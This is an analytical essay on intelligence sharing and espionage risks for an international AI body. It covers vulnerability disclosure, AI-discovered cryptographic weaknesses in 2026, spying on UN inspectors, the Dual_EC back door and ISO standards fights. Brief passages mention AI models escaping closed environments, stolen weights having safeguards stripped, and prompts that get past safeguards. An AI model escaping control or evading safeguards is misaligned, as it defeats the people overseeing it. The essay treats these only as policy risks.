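A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about, and so has had zero days to fix. The NSA can use one to break into a foreign computer, or it can tell the maker. If it tells the maker, the maker will repair the American computers that have the same flaw, but the fix will before long also stop the NSA from using the flaw abroad.

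The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. They work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that has a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA provides the secretariat.
2. The other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them and whether they agree.
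3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a board of officials from security agencies and civilian departments decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. No foreign government or international organisation has a seat. The board may consider the effect on relations with other countries, but no member represents foreign users of the software, such as a hospital in Kenya.

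The government has published few figures. It disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so the government had known about them for some time. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 the makers had since repaired.

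Nobody outside the government can tell whether 39 is a large or small share, because the number of flaws that agencies kept is secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* also reports that loopholes allow agencies to leave some flaws out of the process. The law required public figures going back to 2018, but when the article appeared the government had released only those for 2023. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage does not show how dangerous the flaws it withheld were, or how long it had used the ones it disclosed before disclosing them.

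Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years with a tool called EternalBlue. Someone stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers in some 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and the NotPetya attack followed in June. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses both attacks to illustrate what is at stake when the government uses such flaws.

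The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on how soon somebody else will find it. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 6% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. A Harvard study from the same year, using other data, put the figure at 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate AI models that can search large amounts of code for flaws. If several companies and governments run similar models over the same software, they will presumably find many of the same flaws, and flaws that once stayed secret for years may be rediscovered within weeks. This strengthens the case for disclosure and is the best reason to expect the NSA to share more of its findings than it used to.

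AI could also overwhelm the process. It disclosed about three flaws a month, so agencies could not discuss each of several thousand. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argues that it must change to handle the many flaws AI will discover. The government does not appear to have announced any reform by early December 2026.

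It is also unclear how well the process fits flaws in AI models. A programmer can usually repair a faulty line of code, but a company may have to retrain a model to stop it from leaving a closed environment, and copies may already be running on other people's computers. An AI body could ask members to submit such flaws to their national procedures and to warn it when they tell the developer. This would ask little of members, since the agency would already be sharing the information.

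The body should still check what it receives. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a standard method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The US standards agency withdrew the method the following year. The NSA's defensive advice is usually sound, but the agency also breaks codes, and outsiders cannot always tell which purpose a recommendation serves.

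### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 two AI companies made a discovery that could be used for defense or attack. Most encryption relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the widely used RSA method, for example, the problem is to find two large prime numbers when given only their product. Anyone who finds a shortcut can warn the people who rely on the encryption, or read their messages.

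The companies had published such work before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model in July to find better attacks on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published another theoretical result, about a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government.

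The companies did not publish what they found about codes already in use. On 2 December the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office disclosed only that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA did not name any code that the discoveries had weakened.

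The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private. According to people familiar with the matter, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

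VandeHei gave a similar account on 6 December, in which the Trump administration made the request. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US AI institute about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

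In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries but did not mention a request to pause. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses did not affect the official US post-quantum standards, and both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

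*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted the statement, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

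There probably was a request of this kind. Two news organisations described it, citing unnamed sources, and the companies made a point of arguing publicly against slowing research. The NSA could also ask for a pause on one sensitive subject and truthfully say that it was not slowing AI as a whole. But the exact wording of the request matters a good deal, and nobody has published it.

### Should the research slow down?

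The companies borrowed their argument from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they reveal a discovery that threatens codes in use, so that others have time to prepare, but she distinguishes this from slowing the discoveries themselves.

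Goldwasser reasons, partly from history, that people trust a code because many experts have publicly tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. She also doubts that mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies. If it spreads, a pause would leave defenders ignorant while adversaries kept working. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

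The officials' fear of theft is a serious reply to this. If Chinese spies could copy the companies' results, American research would give China an attack it might otherwise have taken years to find. The NSA pointed out on 2 December that adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Fixing the encryption later will not protect messages that have already been copied.

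Much therefore depends on whether a pause would last long enough to help. The US government has set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest. A pause of a few months would cover only a small part of that period, and a pause of several years would be hard to sustain while other laboratories and countries continued. Continuing research in secure conditions, with better protection against theft, looks more useful than stopping. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which is a step in that direction.

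The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so a small research team that coordinated with the agency would give its codebreakers early knowledge of new weaknesses. No evidence shows that this was the aim, and the NSA's public call to abandon older codes faster is evidence against it, because abandoning them would make the weaknesses less useful. Academics had a similar argument with the agency around 1980, after it obtained a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device and then dropped the order after protests. The two sides settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication, and public cryptography still flourished.

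The companies first told the US government about the findings. The government then told at least one close ally, and everyone else received a short public warning with no technical detail. None of the published accounts mentions any international body.

Companies made these discoveries, not the NSA, so an international body could try to get such information directly from them. Developers could agree to notify the body of serious weaknesses, in general terms, when they notify their own government. Section 3047 covers US intelligence and would not obviously apply to a company's own research, but a company that consults Washington on every disclosure is unlikely to tell the UN first.

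### What even close allies withhold

The ally was Britain, a member of the "Five Eyes" with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cooperation grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to exchange what they learned from foreign communications. The agreement also covered methods and techniques, but either side could withhold these when its "special interests" required.

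Eighty years later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the AI companies' discovery through classified channels from its American partner. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the codes affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Britain had the information but, under the rule of partner consent, left the United States to decide who else could have it.

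The allies also give joint public advice on AI. The NSA lists joint guidance with British, Australian and other partners on building AI systems securely and on using AI safely in industrial equipment. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies jointly called for quick action on the risks from AI. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies also urged a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography in December. An AI body can expect to receive this kind of advice because it is public.

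The allies have sometimes shared means of attack as well. According to documents from Snowden, GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom with a technique developed by the NSA. The two agencies had worked together for some seventy years and were on the same side of the operation. Even among these allies, sharing has limits. After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the mid-1980s, the United States gave it less intelligence for years.

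No agency is publicly known to have handed a current offensive capability to an international body. NATO comes closest. Since 2018 several members, including the United States and Britain, have offered to carry out cyber attacks on its behalf. The country that owns the tool operates it and reports the result, so NATO gets the effect of the attack without learning how it works. A body that includes China and Russia will not get a better arrangement than NATO, whose 32 members are allies bound by a mutual defence treaty.

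The NSA does release tools when it sees an advantage. In 2019 it published Ghidra, a program that helps analysts work out what software does when they lack its source code. Both attackers and defenders use it. But WikiLeaks had already revealed that Ghidra existed, and publishing it did not expose any particular target or flaw.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up a far more powerful secret, its knowledge of how to make atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge in stages. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. The Americans made the offer when they alone had the bomb and expected others to build one, so they stood to gain from a system that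 bound everyone. The NSA might face a similar choice if it came to fear other states' AI more than it valued its own, but it would insist on seeing their secrets too.

Until then, an AI body could ask the NSA a narrower question about its offensive work, such as whether it runs a particular safety test before releasing an AI agent into a network. The agency could answer yes or no without naming a target or a tool. The body could not confirm the answer, but a false one would embarrass the agency if the truth leaked.

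| Request | Likely answer | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that another state is breaking the rules | Often yes, but selectively and with the source removed | It puts pressure on a rival, at some risk to sources and methods | A body that can keep secrets; a president willing to certify or waive; consent from any partner that supplied the evidence |
| Defensive findings, such as software flaws | Sometimes, usually when the maker or the public also learns of them | A repair protects American users but may cost the NSA a way into foreign networks | AI that lets rivals find the same flaws quickly; a duty to notify the body when an agency tells the developer |
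| The NSA's own offensive capabilities | No | Disclosure would help targets defend themselves and let rivals copy the method | A binding agreement under which all the major powers disclose together, with verification; short of that, only general answers about safety rules |

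## Can member states spy through the body, or on it?

Member states have spied both through international bodies and on them. In the 1990s US intelligence hid listening equipment in a camera system that UN weapons inspectors used in Iraq. In the following two decades it intercepted the calls and video conferences of UN officials. The NSA also almost certainly planted a weakness in an encryption method that an international standards organisation adopted. Most of these cases came to light only because an insider talked. An AI body would face all of these risks.

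### How US intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what the inspectors were looking for, so UNSCOM built an intelligence operation with equipment and staff from member governments. US intelligence used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq through two channels, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about only one.

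In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine working as an inspector, suggested that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to record the communications of the Iraqi units hiding weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, the UN body charged with disarming Iraq, approved the plan in 1996. These units also protected President Saddam Hussein and used the same coded frequencies for both jobs, so anyone tracking the weapons could also track him.

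UNSCOM could not decode the recordings and had to send them to Britain, Israel and the United States. In March 1998 the United States took over. It installed automatic monitors that sent the signals to the NSA by satellite, and it let only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. A January 1999 Washington Post article, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reports that Israel had supplied complete transcripts but the NSA returned only partial ones. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections, but UNSCOM had no way to check this.

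The hidden channel used UNSCOM's cameras, which watched more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors originally drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that American intelligence operatives, working as technicians, built the stations and hid antennas inside them. The antennas picked up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which aircraft and satellites can rarely intercept because the beams are narrow. Most of these signals were ordinary military traffic unrelated to forbidden weapons.

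The United States did not tell Ekeus or Butler. A US official explained that it had not wanted to rely on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Ekeus doubted the whole story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas.

Signs appeared well before the press found out. The lead engineer made repeated "maintenance" trips and disclosed so little about them that UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed with him several times. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. UNSCOM's technical staff also noticed short bursts of radio signals when American U-2 spy planes flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions too, and Britain intercepted his report to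 Tehran. In May 1997 GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation and did not get one.

The known channel became public on 6 January 1999. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The same day, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to follow Saddam's movements. A senior US official then told reporters that every American on UNSCOM had worked for UNSCOM. Gellman's article on the hidden antennas appeared on 2 March.

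Inspections had already stopped when these reports appeared. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had refused to let them back. But the reports made it much harder to revive UNSCOM, whose credibility, in the words of the Arms Control Association, "may have been fatally undermined". They also gave Iraq evidence for its old claim that the inspectors were spies, which it had often made to protect what it was hiding. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to search for weapons under the Council's mandate until November 2002.

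### UNMOVIC's stricter rules

Hans Blix, who had earlier led the IAEA, headed the replacement, UNMOVIC. In 1999 a UN panel had recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also wanted the UN to use monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions. The Council largely agreed, and its Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Blix added that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get nothing in return beyond its reports to the Council.

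The rules seem to have held, but they were tested only briefly. UNMOVIC's inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in less than four months before the invasion of March 2003. Saddam accused them of spying too, but nothing comparable to the hidden antennas has come to light since.

The inward-only rule had a gap, however, because American U-2 planes took photographs for UNMOVIC, so the United States could learn which places interested the inspectors. The rule also did not guarantee useful tips. Blix said in June 2003 that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction. Rules about staff could not prevent eavesdropping from outside either. Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home.

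### Listening to the UN and the IAEA

On 31 January 2003 Frank Koza, a senior NSA official, asked GCHQ to help spy on members of the Security Council. The United States wanted the Council to back a war with Iraq, and the NSA was stepping up interception of the delegations whose votes were still in doubt. Koza wanted to know how they would vote, what their negotiating positions were and which countries they depended on. The Mail & Guardian's *US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war* (2003), a copy of the Observer article that broke the story, lists the targeted delegations as Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The Irish Times' *Whistleblower walks free* lists Bulgaria instead of Mexico.

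Katharine Gun, who worked at GCHQ, leaked the message. The Observer showed it to three former intelligence operatives, who judged it authentic. The newspaper also confirmed that Koza worked at the NSA. Britain charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act in November 2003, as she recounts in Statewatch's *UK* (2020), and dropped the case the following year. The United States never put the war resolution to a vote.

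US intelligence also listened to the phone calls of the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, while the Bush administration was trying to prevent his third term. In December 2004, Linzer reported in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* that the administration had dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for reasons to remove him. Officials who had read the transcripts found no wrongdoing, although some thought he sounded too soft on Iran. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed this kind of thing happened. The plan backfired once it was public. A European diplomat quoted by Dawn thought the report "only reinforces ElBaradei", and nobody stood against him.

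*Codename 'Apalachee'* (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2013) reports, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA broke the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences in 2012. In just under three weeks, the number of communications it had decrypted rose from 12 to 458. The NSA gave its highest collection priority to the IAEA's work on arms control. It also found in 2011 that China was spying on the UN, and it took some of what the Chinese had collected.

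The UN's response was mild. A spokesman said that the UN would contact the US authorities and that international law protected it from espionage, according to DW's *UN 'aware' of NSA spying report* (2013). A 1946 convention makes the UN's premises and archives inviolable but sets no penalty for a state that violates them.

The public learned of these operations from Gun, unnamed US officials and Snowden. The UN and the IAEA uncovered none of them, so if an AI body reports no sign of spying, that is weak evidence that nobody is spying on it. The body would also be easier to spy on than the UN was in 2012, because an agency can now have a language model transcribe and summarise all 458 recordings instead of having a person listen to each one.

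### How the NSA won one ISO standard and lost another

An agency can also influence a body openly, by helping to write its technical standards. National standards institutes vote on drafts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2005, ISO adopted a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, the flawed method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, later withdrew.

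Dual_EC generates the numbers from which software makes encryption keys, using two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve:

1. The software starts with a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of one coordinate of the resulting point as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.
3. An outsider who sees the output cannot normally work out s, and so cannot predict what comes next.
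4. But whoever chose the two points could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, recover the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = sP, this gives the next secret number and every output after it.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how Dual_EC got into the ISO standard. By 2003 ISO had its own draft without Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC, including the points P and Q, and ISO based its standard on that text. None of the published versions named the NSA as the designer, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* says it is unclear whether the ISO committee knew.

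In October 2004 a NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, asked where the method's Q had come from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2006 academics showed that the method's output was not properly random, and the following year two Microsoft researchers publicly explained how somebody could have built in a back door. Despite these warnings, NIST kept the method until the Snowden documents appeared in 2013. According to press reports on those documents, the NSA had written the standard and privately called its effort to persuade ISO "a challenge in finesse".

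The NSA had less success with Simon and Speck, two ciphers it published in 2013 for small, cheap devices. It proposed them to ISO the next year, and two of their designers became editors of the draft. Experts from other countries asked the designers to explain their choices and say which attacks they had tried. The NSA offered an explanation only in 2017, and the section on security mostly cited other people's research. At a meeting in Berlin that October, the editors refused to say whether the agency knew of any unpublished attacks.

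National institutes voted 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8 for successive drafts, with others abstaining. ISO wanted consensus, though a two-thirds majority could be enough if consensus was in doubt. The second vote passed that mark, but the objections continued and the third vote fell short. In April 2018, delegates from 16 countries met in Wuhan, where eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained.

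The experts objected that they could not judge Simon and Speck without answers from the NSA. They did not say they had found a back door, and they stressed that cancellation was not a verdict on the ciphers' security. ISO had earlier accepted the American text for Dual_EC although nobody had explained where the points came from. The later committee remembered Dual_EC and knew who had designed Simon and Speck, so it expected the designers to justify them.

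ISO resisted only partly. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* describes two standards, which ISO published in November 2018, for using the Simon and Speck ciphers in radio tags. A different committee was responsible for these standards. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. A drafter who wants a refusal to last should require other committees to consider the reasons for it before they adopt the same proposal.

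The international network of AI institutes could face similar pressure over how to test models. An intelligence agency might argue for a hacking test that doesn't measure what its own adapted model does best, or supply test software with a hidden weakness. The network could require anyone who submits a proposal to name its authors, give reasons for every technical choice and answer questions from outside experts. This would take time and would not suit test questions that must stay secret so developers can't train their models on them.

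A standards body can survive issuing a corrupted standard. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, find that NIST soon regained most of the trust it had lost. NIST told people to stop using the method, reopened the standard to public comment and later removed the method. It also benefited from having no credible replacement, which a new AI body could not count on.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

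Iran says the IAEA has let Iran's enemies use it to spy. On 10 June 2025 an Iranian news agency, citing an intelligence source, reported that secret Israeli documents obtained by Iran proved this. According to TASS, the source said the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in.

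The published documents give the accusation little support. They include an Israeli request to meet the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes another document as a plan for a panel discussion at an American university. Both outlets are Israeli, so they are not neutral, but ambassadors routinely ask to meet the heads of organisations. As described, none of these documents shows the IAEA giving Israel a letter or a name.

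Grossi had himself accused Iran on 9 June, saying the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). This did not answer the charge about Israel. If both accusations were true, Iran had stolen documents from the agency, and Israel was receiving Iranian secrets from it.

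Iran has since repeated and widened its complaint. In September 2026 it said that breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). In November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to the enemy. That month a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), made the narrower complaint that Western media repeatedly get the agency's reports before their official release.

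The narrower complaint is easier to believe, but the agency's staff may not be responsible, because member states also receive confidential reports and any of them can leak one. Governments have leaked other material to influence the agency's work. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme gave the Associated Press a document with calculations about a nuclear explosion. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, thought the IAEA had probably already seen it and warned that careless handling of such material would damage the agency's credibility. By then, Russia was calling the agency's approach "intelligence-driven".

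Inspectors have not been inside the bombed sites since June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026. That June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran denied that they would the same day. In August, Eslami demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites damaged in war (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September, Grossi said that his inspectors had had virtually no access to any Iranian nuclear facility for six months (Israel National News' *IAEA*, 2026).

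Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but said it remained committed to its obligations (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors back in (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

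The bombing alone could explain Iran's refusal, so the accusations of spying are probably not the main cause. But UNSCOM's history makes those accusations easier for other governments to believe. An AI body could prepare for similar accusations by recording who opens each state's files and marking every copy it sends out. If accused, it could show its records to an independent examiner, which would be more convincing than a denial.

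### What an AI body would have to protect

An AI body's appeal to spies depends on what information it holds. The UN's scientific panel works from published research, so there is little to steal beyond drafts and private discussions. The Global Dialogue is a more likely target, especially before governments negotiate their "common understandings" in May 2027, because spies could learn delegations' positions, which the NSA wanted in 2003.

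A body that tested unreleased models would hold far more valuable secrets. A spy agency could learn from its results which model is best at breaking into computers, or which instructions get past a model's safeguards. A copy of a model's weights, which make up the trained model, would be even more valuable, because a thief could remove the safeguards and adapt the model in secret. RAND researchers judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reliably protect weights from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. An international body would then depend for protection on some of the agencies most likely to spy on it.

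| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting: the body hires its own staff and checks their ties to governments and companies | A member placing its agents on the staff | Fewer experts to choose from; members gain a say in hiring if their agencies do the checks |
| Separated data: each model's results have their own encryption key, and few people can open them | One thief or break-in exposing everything | Slower work; staff may miss a fault that two models share |
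| Holding less: the body tests models on the developer's computers and deletes what it no longer needs | Theft of weights and detailed results | The body can't repeat a test later, and the developer may swap the model |
| Inward-only intelligence: members can send tips but receive only the reports that all members get | Members using the body to collect intelligence for themselves | Agencies may send fewer tips; the body must analyse them itself |

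Holding less information is the best of these safeguards, because it still works when the body fails to notice a spy. The body can run most tests without a copy of a model's weights, and it should refuse one if a developer offers it. But it cannot delete everything, because if it accuses a state of cheating, it needs to keep its evidence, including evidence the state wants destroyed.

Vetting staff is less reliable. The United States knew that its technicians in Iraq were intelligence operatives and was unlikely to tell a UN personnel officer. UNSCOM might have done better to check the equipment. An AI body could buy its computers and test software on the open market, and have specialists from rival states jointly examine them before use and after each repair. This would be slow and expensive, and the specialists could still miss a well-hidden flaw.

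The body also needs a safe way for staff to report suspicions. UNSCOM's technicians noticed the strange signals, and its director of operations had doubts about the engineer, but the director answered to the government that had sent the engineer. An AI body could let staff report to an inspector from outside the countries involved, and protect them from dismissal or recall during the investigation. Some reports would be mistaken, and a rival agency could plant false ones to discredit honest staff.

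## Why inspection that proves compliance can also expose secrets

A state that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors, because the access they need to check its compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off, argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control, and uses a mathematical model to show when it makes a deal impossible.

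### The model

Two states, A and B, are dividing something they both want, such as influence over a region. B could build new weapons, and A wants to know whether it is doing so. Each round goes as follows:

1. A makes B an offer, or takes costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
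3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, B tries to arm, because A would have to make better offers to an armed B. A may respond with war or an arms race, either of which hurts both states. Under a deal, A rewards B for staying unarmed and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating.

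The deal must be transparent enough to deter B:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the chance that A finds out multiplied by S, the joint gain from keeping the deal. S is the most that A can offer B and later take away. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, where W is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had armed and P is what B gets if A punishes it. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because both states value the future a little less than the present. This condition sets L, the lowest useful detection rate.

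The deal must also be secure enough for B:

1 + δM(τ) + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here M(τ) is what A could get from a conflict by using everything it had learned from monitoring. C is what B could expect if it shut the inspectors out, tried to arm and failed. The right side is the total value the two states have to share, now and in future. If their payoffs from breaking the deal add up to more than this total, no way of dividing it will keep both states in the deal. M rises as monitoring reveals more, so this condition sets an upper limit, H, on the safe detection rate.

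A deal that relies on inspection needs a detection rate between L and H, so it is possible only if L ≤ H. If A can detect cheating at rate L with its own satellites and spies, the states need no inspectors and the trade-off does not arise. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The model leaves out the cost of inspectors and assumes that A never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think that a few false alarms would change little, but many would make a deal harder to sustain, since B could be punished even while complying.

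Coe and Vaynman conclude in their online appendix that, without a deal, B keeps A out even though both know that B is trying to arm. Since A already knows this, B closes itself only to stop A from exploiting what it would see. For any inspectorate, a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state is cheating.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example is much simpler than the model and treats the danger that A will exploit a secret as a fixed loss to B. Suppose B gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if A catches it. B no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 10/(10 + 30), or 25%.

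Now suppose that the chance of leaking an important secret is 0.8 times the detection rate, that a leak would reduce B's payoff by 40, and that the deal is worth 6 to B. B will accept a detection rate of at most 6/(0.8 × 40), or 18.75%. That is below 25%, so no deal is possible, although both states would like one.

| Change to the example | Lowest rate that deters cheating | Highest rate B accepts | Is a deal possible? |
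|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 18.75% | No |
| Inspectors leak half as much | 25% | 37.5% | Yes, from 25% to 37.5% |
| The loss from being caught rises from 30 to 50 | 16.7% | 18.75% | Yes, but barely |
| Inspectors leak half as much, and the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 30 | 50% | 37.5% | No |

Halving the leakage makes the deal workable, even if inspectors get no better at catching cheating. A harsher penalty also helps, because a smaller chance of detection can then deter B. But if the gain from cheating grows, as it may with AI, even the improved inspections fail.

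### Evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, hoping to resume them after sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because full inspection would have shown the United States how to get past Saddam Hussein's guards while it was trying to have him overthrown. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to examine both.

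Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the risk to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive, but Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, is more doubtful because removing Saddam had been official US policy since 1998.

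Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspection was feasible, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. But Britain refused to be inspected because it did not want other countries to know that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It also feared that France, on learning this, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

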